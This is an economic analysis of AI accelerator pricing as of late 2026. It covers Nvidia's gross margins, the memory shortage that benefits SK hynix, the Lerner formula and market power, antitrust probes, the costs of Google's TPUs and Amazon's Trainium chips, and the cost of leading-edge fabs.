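Until October 2026, Nvidia's suppliers became more profitable without reducing Nvidia's profit margin. Over the year to the third quarter, SK hynix's operating margin rose from 47% to 80%, and TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% to 66.4%. Nvidia's gross margin rose too, from 73.4% to 74.8%. Much of SK hynix's extra profit probably came from buyers of ordinary memory, such as makers of phones and PCs.

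In November 2025, Kress said that input costs were rising but that Nvidia was working to keep its gross margin in the mid-seventies (Motley Fool, *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)*, 2025). Nvidia kept it there for the next four quarters.

In August 2026, Kress told investors to expect less because of rising memory prices: "The magnitude of the price increase has exceeded our prior expectations." Kress added that prices would rise further in 2027 and that AI was causing much of the shortage. Nvidia would also pay more for the ordinary memory in its racks, which makes up half of the estimated cost of a Vera Rubin Superchip.

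Nvidia forecast that its gross margin would fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027, then settle at 72–73% over the following year as price increases took effect. In November it repeated the January-quarter forecast in a press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

A drop of about three points sounds small, but it means that costs rise from $25.20 to $28.50 for every $100 of sales, an increase of 13%. The January quarter also has an extra week, which makes the forecast revenue of $130 billion look like faster growth than it is. These are the weekly averages, using the middle of Nvidia's forecast:

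| Weekly average | Quarter to October 2026 | Forecast for quarter to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Production cost | $2.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Gross profit | $6.7 billion | $6.6 billion |

If the forecast is right, higher costs will absorb all of the extra revenue. But it may be too cautious, since Nvidia beat its October-quarter forecasts of $108 billion in revenue and a 74% margin. In a translated transcript of the November call, Kress attributed the higher margin to the mix of products sold.

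A lower profit margin also doesn't have to mean less profit per chip. Suppose a Rubin GPU sells for $55,000, Morgan Stanley's estimate of what cloud companies pay, and costs $9,200 to make with memory at 2026 prices. Nvidia makes $45,800, a margin of 83%. At the memory price reported for 2027, the cost rises to $14,700. If Nvidia raises the price by the same $5,500, it still makes $45,800 per chip, but its margin falls to 76%. To keep the margin at 83%, it would have to raise the price by about $33,000 instead.

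Nvidia hasn't published the size of its price increases. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reported that some customers had received notice of AI server price increases of more than 15%, linked to the cost of memory.

Nvidia is also getting a larger share of what customers spend on data centres because it sells them more of the equipment. By its own rough figures, it earned about $18 billion from each gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang said in August that the total cost of a gigawatt had risen from about $30 billion to $60 billion over five years. This suggests that Nvidia's share rose from about 60% to 67%.

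Companies that already own accelerators have also gained. Kress said in November that some customers were renewing multi-year Hopper rentals at up to twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since launch. The owners bought those chips at earlier prices, so the increase is mostly profit.

Nvidia has also begun to take a share of this rental income. Under an arrangement it described in August, it promises to pay for part of a neocloud's capacity if no one else does, which makes it easier for the neocloud to borrow. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the rental revenue above the guaranteed minimum. "We get paid twice", Kress said, once for the hardware and again from the rent. But if demand for compute falls, Nvidia will have to pay for capacity that nobody else wants while its chip sales are also falling.

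## Why does competition not bring the price down to cost?

The $28,600 gap between the price of a B200 and its production cost should attract rivals. A company that could make an equally good chip for $6,400 could sell it for $20,000 and still make a large profit. Another could then charge $15,000, and so on until the price was close to cost.

There are three main explanations for why competition hasn't brought the price of accelerators down to cost. Nvidia may need to charge more than each chip costs to make in order to recover its fixed costs. It may have market power, meaning that customers keep buying at a high price because they lack a good alternative. Or accelerators may be scarce, in which case the price stays high enough to limit demand to the number of chips available.

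### Fixed costs

Huang said in March 2024 that developing Blackwell had cost about $10 billion. Spread over about 5 million chips, that is $2,000 each, or 7% of the gap.

The $10 billion leaves out sales, administration and the earlier research that Blackwell builds on. But NVIDIA's total operating expenses were only 11% of gross profit in the quarter to October 2026, at $9.2 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion. At the 2025 rate, operating expenses come to about $3,600 per B200, which still leaves $25,000 of the gap unexplained.

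Successful chip projects have to pay for the ones that fail, but that risk seems too small to explain the gap between price and cost. A gap of $28,600 per chip on 5 million chips is $143 billion. Nvidia could have expected to recover its $10 billion even if Blackwell had only a one in fourteen chance of success, and a company with Nvidia's record surely had better odds than that.

Fixed costs do more to explain why Nvidia has so few rivals. Suppose a new company also has to spend $10 billion on development and $6,400 on each chip. The number of chips it must sell to recover the $10 billion depends on the price:

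| Price per chip | Sales needed to recover $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $35,000 | 350,000 |
| $20,000 | 740,000 |
| $10,000 | 2.8 million |
| $6,400 | No number is enough |

Whether the new company enters depends on the price it expects after entering. At $35,000 it could recover its development costs with only 7% of Blackwell's volume, but its entry could push the price down. If the two companies' chips are equally good and both can make plenty of them, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, until the price reaches the production cost of $6,400 and neither recovers its development costs. A company that expects this will stay out, however high the price is now. Real chips differ, so the price wouldn't fall that far, and AMD did enter. Fixed costs can therefore keep the price high by discouraging entry, but they don't determine how high it is.

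### Market power

If a company raises its price slightly, it earns more on each unit but loses some sales. Its profit is highest when the two effects cancel out. For a price P and a production cost c, that happens when:

(P − c) / P = 1 / ε

This is the Lerner formula, after the economist Abba Lerner. The left side is the gross margin, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises its price by 1%.

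An 82% margin implies an elasticity of about 1.2. Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 chips at $35,000 and raises the price by 1%. The extra $350 per chip brings in about $350,000, but Nvidia loses about 12 sales, each worth $28,600 in gross profit, or about the same amount in total. If customers had better alternatives and the elasticity were 2, the most profitable margin would be 50%.

The calculation doesn't show that Nvidia has market power, because it derives the elasticity from the margin. Testing the explanation would require a separate estimate of how many sales Nvidia would lose at a higher price. This is hard to estimate while Nvidia sells every chip it can get and keeps its prices private.

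The formula also assumes that the company wants the highest possible profit now and can make as many units as customers will buy. Nvidia might charge less than the formula implies to keep customers for the future, or because a cheaper GPU helps it sell networking equipment. Large customers may also negotiate a lower price. In these cases the true elasticity would be below 1.2. During a shortage, it could be above 1.2.

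Customers probably find it hard to leave Nvidia. The best-known reason is CUDA, the software developers use to program its GPUs. In *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, called CUDA the only such software fully compatible with the GPUs AI developers had come to need. It also noted that alternatives were beginning to appear.

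A company that switches to another chip has to adapt and retest its software. If this cost $50 million, a company buying 10,000 accelerators would need to save $5,000 on each to make switching worthwhile, while a company buying 200,000 would need to save only $250. Switching costs therefore tie smaller customers to Nvidia more than they tie the largest ones, which can also afford to design their own chips.

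Nvidia also sells the connections that let the 72 GPUs in a rack work as one machine, so a rival has to match the whole system. Many data centres can get only a limited amount of power, which makes a cheaper but less efficient chip unattractive. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* quotes Huang as saying "I love constraints" because they leave customers no choice but to buy the best product.

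Nvidia's rough figures for Vera Rubin show how large this effect can be. A gigawatt of capacity costs $60 billion to build, of which Nvidia gets about $40 billion. Suppose a rival's hardware does 30% less work with the same power. To match Nvidia's cost per unit of work, the rival's whole site could cost at most 70% of $60 billion, or $42 billion. The building and other equipment would still cost $20 billion, so the rival could charge at most $22 billion for its hardware, 45% less than Nvidia.

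A rival also needs memory and packaging, much of which Nvidia has ordered in advance. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total equals more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate. A fast-growing company has to order early, and its orders help suppliers pay for new factories, but they also leave less supply for competitors.

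An extended version of the formula shows why this matters. If Nvidia has a share s of the market, the elasticity it faces is:

ε = m / s + r × (1 − s) / s

Here m is the elasticity of demand for all accelerators, and r is the percentage by which rivals increase their sales when the price rises by 1%. Suppose Nvidia's share is 70%. If its rivals can't get the parts to expand, r is zero, and an m of 0.85 is enough to make the elasticity of demand for Nvidia's chips 1.2. If rivals could increase their sales by 2% for each 1% rise in price, that elasticity would be 2.1. Nvidia's most profitable margin would then be about 48%, and a chip that costs $6,400 to make would sell for about $12,300. Part of Nvidia's market power may therefore depend on the shortage of parts.

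### What competition authorities have alleged

France's competition authority raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. In an opinion the next year, it listed possible abuses by chip suppliers, including price fixing, restricting production, unfair contract terms and treating customers unequally. It also raised concerns about dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The authority described these as potential risks and did not find that Nvidia had committed any of the abuses.

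In July 2026 the official leading the investigation said it was nearly finished, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (2026). The authority had not yet issued formal charges. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales, which would be about $43 billion if Nvidia's 2026 sales reach $428 billion. That is a little over half of Nvidia's operating profit in the October quarter. The authority can also order a company to change its behaviour, which could matter more than a fine.

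The US Justice Department has spent years investigating Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressures buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The department is also asking whether buying Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, would let Nvidia harm its rivals.

Another inquiry concerns Groq, a start-up that designs AI chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, in a deal worth $17 billion to $20 billion, depending on the report. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a merger review. The licence is not exclusive, so Groq can still license its technology to others, but it has lost the people who designed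 that technology.

LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financial support for neoclouds that buy its chips could also lead to an antitrust case. China's market regulator has gone further than the French and US authorities. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia says it follows the rules and wins customers because its technology is better.

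These investigations mostly concern whether Nvidia has unfairly kept out rivals. US law lets a company charge a high price if it gained its position lawfully, so even a clear verdict would not show how much of the $28,600 comes from market power.

### Scarcity

In a shortage, the last buyer to get a chip sets the price by how much they are willing to pay.

The invented product from the previous section shows how scarcity and market power interact. Each unit costs 20 to make, and buyers want 100 − P units at price P. The table compares a single seller with many competing sellers.

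| | Factories can make 20 units | Factories can make 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | Price of 80, 20 units sold | Price of 60, 40 units sold |
| Many competing sellers | Price of 80, 20 units sold | Price of 20, 80 units sold |

Competition makes no difference to the price during the shortage. It matters only once there is enough capacity, because a single seller will then leave some of it unused to keep the price at 60.

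The Lerner formula also gives the wrong margin during the shortage. At a price of 80, a 1% increase would reduce sales from 20 to 19.2, so the elasticity is 4 and the formula gives a margin of 25%. The actual margin is 75% because the single seller has already sold all its supply and can't lower the price to sell more, as it would like to.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. It calculated these shares by multiplying the number of each chip by the parts needed per chip, then comparing the totals with world supply. It also allowed for the time between making the parts and shipping the chip, about 16 weeks for logic and 8 weeks for packaging.

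A 90% share doesn't prove a shortage. Factories make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI chips, so AI companies would use nearly all of them even if there were plenty. The four companies' share of HBM also rose partly because US export controls stopped sales to China, which left more memory for everyone else.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) provides better evidence. All three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix, and even for the lithography machines. They would have had little reason to make these offers if they could simply buy more chips.

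Packaging was the tightest limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, and the four companies' share of it fell to between 80% and 85%. By then memory had become the tightest limit, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027.

Logic chips have been less of a problem because accelerator companies could outbid the makers of phones and PCs for the same wafers. Outbidding them will become harder as Rubin moves to TSMC's 3 nm process and AI chips need a larger share of the supply.

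Scarcity alone can't explain why Nvidia keeps most of the profit. If memory limits the number of accelerators, and several equally good chip designers compete for it, they should bid up its price until the memory makers have most of the profit. At 2025 yields, each working B200 used about 240 GB of memory, including what was lost in failed packages. Nvidia made an operating profit of about $25,000 on each chip, so it could have paid another $104 per gigabyte before losing money. It paid about $15 per gigabyte, and even the prices reported for HBM4 in 2027 are only $32 to $40.

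The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) helps to explain why customers pay so much for a B200, but the memory makers don't get most of that money. Part of the reason is that annual contracts slow down price increases. Nvidia's market power also helps to explain it. Nvidia's rivals probably can't afford to pay nearly as much for memory, because customers pay less for their chips, and Nvidia is by far the largest buyer, with over 75% of HBM consumption by the end of 2025.

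### Memory as a test case

The memory market has gone from a glut to a severe shortage in three years. The 2025 figures below come from the growth rates in Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

| SK hynix | Revenue | Operating costs | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, full year | 32.8 trillion won | 40.5 trillion won | −24% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 24.4 trillion won | 13.1 trillion won | 47% |
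| Third quarter of 2026 | 104.6 trillion won | 21.3 trillion won | 80% |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by 328% while costs rose by 63%. If output had grown as fast as costs, the average price would have risen to 2.6 times its earlier level. We don't know how much of the revenue growth came from price and how much from volume, but a price rise of that size fits what SK hynix reported for the latest quarter. The average price of its DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, rose by a "high-20%", according to MarketWatch's *SK Hynix delivered on third-quarter results* (2026). Four quarterly increases of 28% would multiply the price by 2.7.

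The same three companies led the memory chip market in 2023 and 2026. Memory chips follow common technical standards, so buyers can change supplier far more easily than they can leave CUDA. SK hynix had expensive factories to pay for in 2023 too, but it still made a loss, since a supplier's high fixed costs don't make buyers pay more.

Besides the changes in demand and capacity, SK hynix now sells a larger share of advanced products with higher margins, such as HBM and server memory. But this shift can hardly explain prices rising by more than a quarter in three months.

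Memory makers probably also benefit from there being only three large ones. Each can see that building too many factories would hurt its own prices, and they have colluded before. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices. But there were just as few makers in 2023, when they lost money, so the lack of competitors can't explain the change on its own. It may explain why margins went as high as 80% once memory ran short.

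The memory market therefore shows that a shortage can produce a margin as high as Nvidia's without anything like CUDA, though Nvidia's own margin may have a different cause.

### Why new capacity takes years

A memory maker that wants to expand has to build a factory, equip it, and adjust the process until enough chips work. Customers also have to test the chips before using them. The wait for equipment alone has grown to between one and two years, according to an analyst quoted by MarketWatch. HBM takes more factory capacity than the same amount of ordinary memory, so total memory output grows more slowly than the number of factories.

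Memory makers also have reason to be careful about building factories, because a factory started during a shortage may open during a glut, as they learned in 2023. Long-term contracts shift some of this risk to customers. Nam reported that SK hynix had signed them with 14 large cloud companies, covering over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The contracts make it safer to build, but they may also keep prices high after the shortage ends.

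SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Samsung expects no relief for buyers before 2028, according to a headline in DIGITIMES, which attributed the company's record quarter to higher prices rather than more chips. Both companies benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because worried customers sign longer contracts. Investors seem less convinced, since even after SK hynix's record results, its shares cost only 3.1 times its forecast profit per share for 2027, which is very low for a company whose profits investors expect to last.

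### Why Nvidia may charge less than it could

Nvidia could probably have charged more for the chips it sells to rental companies. Most of the recent rise in rental prices has been profit for those companies, which would earn only an ordinary profit if Nvidia charged as much as buyers would pay.

Nvidia has good reasons not to charge more. A higher price gives customers more incentive to design their own chips or adapt their software to AMD's, and they may not come back when the shortage ends. If Nvidia charged $5,000 more on each of 5 million chips, it would earn an extra $25 billion now. But if it later lost a million sales as a result, each worth $28,600 in gross profit, it would lose $28.6 billion.

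A low price also leaves Nvidia with more orders than it can fill, so it has to decide which customers get chips. That gives it influence over them, because a company that buys from a rival may worry about waiting longer for Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department's investigation could settle whether Nvidia has used this influence.

### If supply catches up

The three explanations imply very different prices for a chip like the B200 once anyone who wants one can get it. The table shows the price under each, assuming it is the only explanation and component prices don't change.

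| Only explanation | Price once supply catches up | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | About $10,000 | Nvidia needs $6,400 for production and $3,600 for everything else |
| Market power | Still about $35,000 | Nvidia leaves spare capacity unused |
| Scarcity | Close to $6,400, perhaps lower during a glut | Sellers with spare chips undercut each other |

The most likely result is somewhere between these prices. In the fiscal year to January 2022, before the AI boom, Nvidia's gross margin was 65%. The next year it had many unsold gaming cards, and its margin fell to 57%. Memory makers were soon losing money in their own glut, but Nvidia still sold its products for more than twice what they cost. At those margins, a chip that costs $6,400 to make would sell for between $15,000 and $18,000. This is only a rough guide because gaming cards were a much larger part of Nvidia's business then, and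 its position in AI has grown stronger since.

Nvidia's supply commitments could push the price lower. A company with market power keeps its price up by making fewer chips, but Nvidia has already promised to buy the parts. If demand falls after it has paid for them, using them adds little cost. In the earlier example, a single seller with enough capacity charges 60 when each unit costs 20 to make. If it has already paid that 20 and can't get it back, its most profitable price falls to 50.

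## Do buyers who design their own chips pay less?

Google pays about $12,000 for a TPU v7 (Ironwood), which does roughly as much computation as a $35,000 Nvidia B200. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so it pays Broadcom's margin instead of Nvidia's larger one.

### What Google and Amazon pay

Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom between $4,600 and $5,500 to produce. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn about the same gross margin as the whole company, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that the margin was 45–50%.

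Epoch AI uses a margin of 60%, with a range of 50% to 65%. For a chip that costs $5,050 to make, the middle of the cost range, a 60% margin gives a price of $12,600. The price would be $10,100 at 50% and $14,400 at 65%. The median price in Epoch AI's simulation is $12,000, and other analysts' estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

At $12,000, Google saves $23,000 compared with a B200. About $21,650 of that comes from the smaller margin, and the other $1,350 comes from a lower production cost.

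Amazon does more of the work itself through Annapurna Labs, a chip designer it bought. It also uses two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, which reportedly earn much less from Amazon's Trainium chips than Broadcom does from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2, launched in late 2024, costs Amazon about $4,000.

The next table compares these chips with a B200. Computing speeds are in petaFLOPS (quadrillions of operations per second) for 8-bit numbers. The TPU figure is based on TrendForce's figure of 42,500 petaFLOPS for a full pod of 9,216 chips.

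| | TPU v7 | Trainium2 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price to the buyer | $12,000 | $4,000 | $35,000 |
| Peak computation (petaFLOPS) | 4.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 7.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Price per petaFLOPS | $2,600 | $3,100 | $7,800 |
| Price per terabyte per second | $1,600 | $1,400 | $4,400 |

Google and Amazon pay between a third and two fifths of Nvidia's price for the same peak performance. But if Nvidia sold the B200 at its production cost of $6,400, it would cost less than either company's chips per unit of peak performance ($1,400 per petaFLOPS) and memory bandwidth ($800 per terabyte per second). Google and Amazon pay less because they avoid Nvidia's margin, and there is no sign that they have found a cheaper way to produce computing power.

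The table favours the TPU in one respect, because it leaves out calculations with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's chip can do these faster, while the TPU v7 has no hardware for them.

The saving also shrinks once the rest of the data centre is included. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) estimated in *TPUv7* that Google's total cost of ownership, meaning everything it pays to run a chip over its life, was about 44% lower for a TPU v7 than for a GB200. The chip alone is about 66% cheaper than a B200, but designing the chip doesn't reduce what Google pays for the building and electricity.

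Google is also trying to reduce Broadcom's share. According to Peddie's *Ironwood chetyorka*, it has brought in the Taiwanese chip company MediaTek, which charges less, to handle the chip's input and output circuits and coordinate manufacturing with TSMC, while Broadcom still develops the high-performance cores.

Meta and Microsoft are further behind. Meta, which also works with Broadcom, said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips and published little about them.

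### How many chips make a design worthwhile?

A company that designs its own chip has to pay for engineers, test chips and software before it saves anything. The number of Nvidia chips it must replace to recover that money is:

break-even volume = design cost / saving per Nvidia chip replaced

Companies rarely publish design costs, so the next table assumes two values. The lower one, $1 billion, is a guess for a company that leaves much of the work to a partner. The higher one, $10 billion, is what Huang said Blackwell cost to develop.

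| Situation | Saving per B200 replaced | Break-even at $1 billion | Break-even at $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chip costs $12,000 and matches a B200 | $23,000 | 43,000 | 435,000 |
| Same, but Nvidia offers a 30% discount | $12,500 | 80,000 | 800,000 |
| Own chip is half as fast, no discount | $11,000 | 91,000 | 909,000 |
| Own chip is half as fast, 30% discount | $500 | 2 million | 20 million |

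A chip half as fast saves much less because the company needs two, which together cost $24,000, to replace one B200. The real saving would be even smaller, since two chips also need more servers and usually more power.

Google passes most of these tests. Peddie reports in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* that forecasts of Google's 2026 TPU production rose from about 2 million to about 4 million, with 7 million expected in 2028. Even a $10 billion design would add only $2,500 per chip if spread over 4 million chips. Amazon had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. About 1.5 of them, or $6,000 worth, match an H100, which sold for around $26,000 in 2025. If Amazon would otherwise have bought H100s, it saved roughly $19 billion on chips.

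A company that wants 1,000 accelerators would pay $1 million per chip for even the cheaper design. It would have to pay again for the next generation, and the chip might fail. Intel, which sells its Gaudi accelerators to other companies, missed a $500 million sales target in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in 2025.

Large buyers still pay for wafers, packaging and memory, including the suppliers' profits. These make up about 42% of what Google pays for a TPU v7, against 18% of the price of a B200, so a rise in memory prices raises Google's cost by a larger percentage. If a later TPU had the same 192 GB of memory but used HBM4, for which Broadcom reportedly pays $36 per gigabyte, instead of HBM3E at $15, the memory would cost about $4,000 more. If Broadcom also took a 60% margin on the increase, Google would pay about $10,000 more, so it has a strong reason to negotiate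 the memory separately.

### What outside customers pay

Google now rents TPUs through its cloud, sells them to customers for their own data centres, and supplies them through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Its best-known customer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which agreed in 2025 to use up to a million TPUs.

Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic would buy about 400,000 of these chips from Broadcom, in finished racks, for roughly $10 billion, or about $25,000 each. That is 31% to 49% less than analysts' estimates of $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU for a GB200 rack. Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google for an estimated $42 billion, a price that also covers the building, power and operation.

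Google keeps part of the saving when it rents out its chips. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's total cost of using a TPU is 44% lower than for a GB200, while an outside customer's could be up to 30% lower. If using a GB200 costs $100, the TPU costs Google $56 and the customer as little as $70. At that price, the customer saves $30 and Google makes $14.

Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems for $84 billion in 2027, at a gross margin of 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That is about $26 billion per gigawatt, compared with $40 billion for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, though the two systems may do different amounts of computing per gigawatt.

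An outside buyer pays two margins, one to Broadcom and one to Google. If Google added a 30% margin to a $12,000 TPU, it would charge $17,100 for a chip that costs about $5,050 to make. The combined margin would be 70%, not far below Nvidia's company-wide margin of 74.8%.

Whether the TPU is worth buying depends on what it is used for. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran the same open model on a TPU v7, a B200 and a B300, using 8-bit numbers. When each user received 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. At 20 tokens a second, the TPU produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200.

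The TPU did worse against Nvidia's full rack. A GB300 rack can read a prompt on some chips and write the answer on others, which Google's software for outside customers could not yet do well. At medium response times, the rack produced about 30% more work per dollar than the TPU. The TPU results also took hundreds of hours of engineering on a single model. A small company probably couldn't afford that work, but Anthropic can, and it has former Google engineers who know the chips.

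### AMD's prices

AMD sells to anyone, so its customers don't have to pay to design a chip. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's MI300X sold for $10,000 to $15,000, with Microsoft paying about $10,000. Demand for its successor, the MI325X, was weak, and large customers got discounts. AMD then charged $22,000 to $25,000 for the MI350X and $25,000 to $30,000 for the MI355X, which both compete with Blackwell.

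The MI355X is 14% to 29% cheaper than a $35,000 B200. AMD has roughly doubled its prices in two generations as its chips have improved, and it charges far more than Google pays Broadcom. As long as parts are in short supply, AMD has little reason to undercut Nvidia by much.

### Have these chips lowered Nvidia's prices?

Nvidia's published results show no sign that buyers who design their own chips pay less. Its gross margin rose slightly in the year to October 2026, while Google was expanding its TPU sales, and Nvidia has announced price increases for 2027. In September 2024, SemiAnalysis reported the clearest price cut, a recent reduction in the H100's price to between $20,000 and $23,000, but Blackwell was about to replace the H100 and Google was not yet selling TPUs for other companies' data centres.

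The shortage probably explains why competition has had so little effect. A TPU needs the same kind of memory and packaging as an Nvidia chip, so when Google makes more TPUs, less of both is left for everyone else, and the total supply of computation may hardly change. Prices might still have been higher without the TPU, but nobody outside Nvidia can check what the company would have charged.

Companies that design their own chips still buy Nvidia's. In August 2026 Amazon agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

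Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI got an effective discount of about 30% on its Nvidia hardware because it could threaten to switch to TPUs, though it had not used any. In their view, Nvidia invests in AI companies to avoid cutting its prices, because price cuts would reduce its gross margin and alarm investors.

But Nvidia's investment in a customer is a discount only if Nvidia pays more for the shares than they are worth. Suppose an AI company buys $35 billion of hardware and Nvidia buys $10 billion of its shares. If other investors would have paid $8 billion for those shares, the discount is $2 billion, or 6% of the hardware price. It would be nearly 30% only if the shares were worthless.

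Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports $23.7 billion in gains across all the company's shareholdings in the six months to July 2026. Some of those gains are unrealized, but they make it hard to describe the investments as simple rebates.

### Why Nvidia's customers pay different prices

SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs between $3.2 million and $3.5 million depending on whether a hyperscaler or a neocloud is buying, a difference of about 9%. Apple, which buys far fewer, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million for the newer GB300 rack. Most of the extra price may reflect the better chip.

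Some customers also get longer to pay. The average time Nvidia waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter because of large agreements with customers with good credit ratings. A company that borrows at 6% a year and pays six months later saves about 3% of the price.

Early delivery can be worth more than either. A cloud company that receives a B200 three months sooner can earn an extra $14,500 before running costs, based on SemiAnalysis's rental figure of $6.62 an hour. Patel and colleagues expected that neoclouds would have to choose between hosting TPUs and getting Rubin chips early. They were inferring how Nvidia allocates chips, and Nvidia describes itself as a neutral partner to all neoclouds.

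Nvidia also helps customers get financing. Its guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, but it had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of this is for a data-centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Hong notes in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026) that Nvidia had reportedly considered guaranteeing about $250 billion.

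The Ohio guarantee covers parts of the rent and power payments and some of the site's future value, but not the chips. It takes effect in stages as buildings open from 2028, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. In return, the site will use only Nvidia's hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion.

The guarantee is worth much less to OpenAI than its maximum amount. If it lowered the annual cost of financing the site by two percentage points on an average of $50 billion, OpenAI would save $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over a five-year generation of hardware. That is about 3% of what OpenAI would pay Nvidia for the equipment.

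Hong reported concern that such deals create artificial demand for chips. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* argues that this is not circular financing because OpenAI will pay the rent and another tenant could use the site if OpenAI left. But Nvidia expects about a quarter of its business next year to come from AI labs that need its financial support, so some of that demand would probably disappear without the support.

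Selective help also costs Nvidia less than a general price cut. A 10% price cut on 5 million chips that sell for $35,000 each would cost it $17.5 billion. Giving the same amount of help per chip to customers who buy a quarter of the chips would cost $4.4 billion, and the other customers would still pay full price.

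## Would cheaper factories lower the price?

If TSMC cut its wafer prices by 30%, a B200 would cost Nvidia about $270 less to make, which is under 1% of the chip's $35,000 price. Even free wafers would save only about $900. Building more factories could lower the price by much more, provided they make whatever is in short supply.

### What a leading-edge fab costs

A chip factory, or fab, for the newest processes costs more than $20 billion. TSMC has filed plans for a $22.6 billion site in Texas that would start making 2 nm or more advanced chips in 2031, as Downing (2026) reported in *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. Its Arizona plans total $265 billion for 12 wafer fabs and packaging plants and a research centre, or about $22 billion each.

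Tools and equipment make up $14 billion of the Texas budget, or 62%. Their share of the yearly cost is higher, because tools go out of date long before buildings do. If TSMC spreads the cost of the tools over five years and the other $8.6 billion over twenty, the tools cost $2.8 billion a year and everything else costs $430 million.

Accountants call these yearly charges depreciation, and they are the same whether the fab is full or half empty. A fab running at 80% of capacity has 25% more depreciation per wafer than a full one, and a fab running at 50% has twice as much. A wafer from a half-empty fab in a cheap country can therefore cost more to make than one from a busy fab in an expensive country.

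Equipment accounts for well over two thirds of the cost of a wafer, and the main toolmakers charge similar prices worldwide, according to TechPowerUp (2025). Labour is less than 2%, according to Xataka On's *TSMC Has Always Claimed Making Chips in the U.S. Is More Expensive*. That leaves at most about 30% for buildings, materials, electricity, water and everything else, so low wages and cheap power can't make a wafer 30% cheaper. Cheaper tools could, but tool prices are rising. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave inflation in tool prices as one reason for a larger investment budget.

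### How much more does a fab cost outside Taiwan?

TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, says building a fab in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan (quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet*, 2026). Yet the research firm TechInsights estimates that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan (TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes the cost model).

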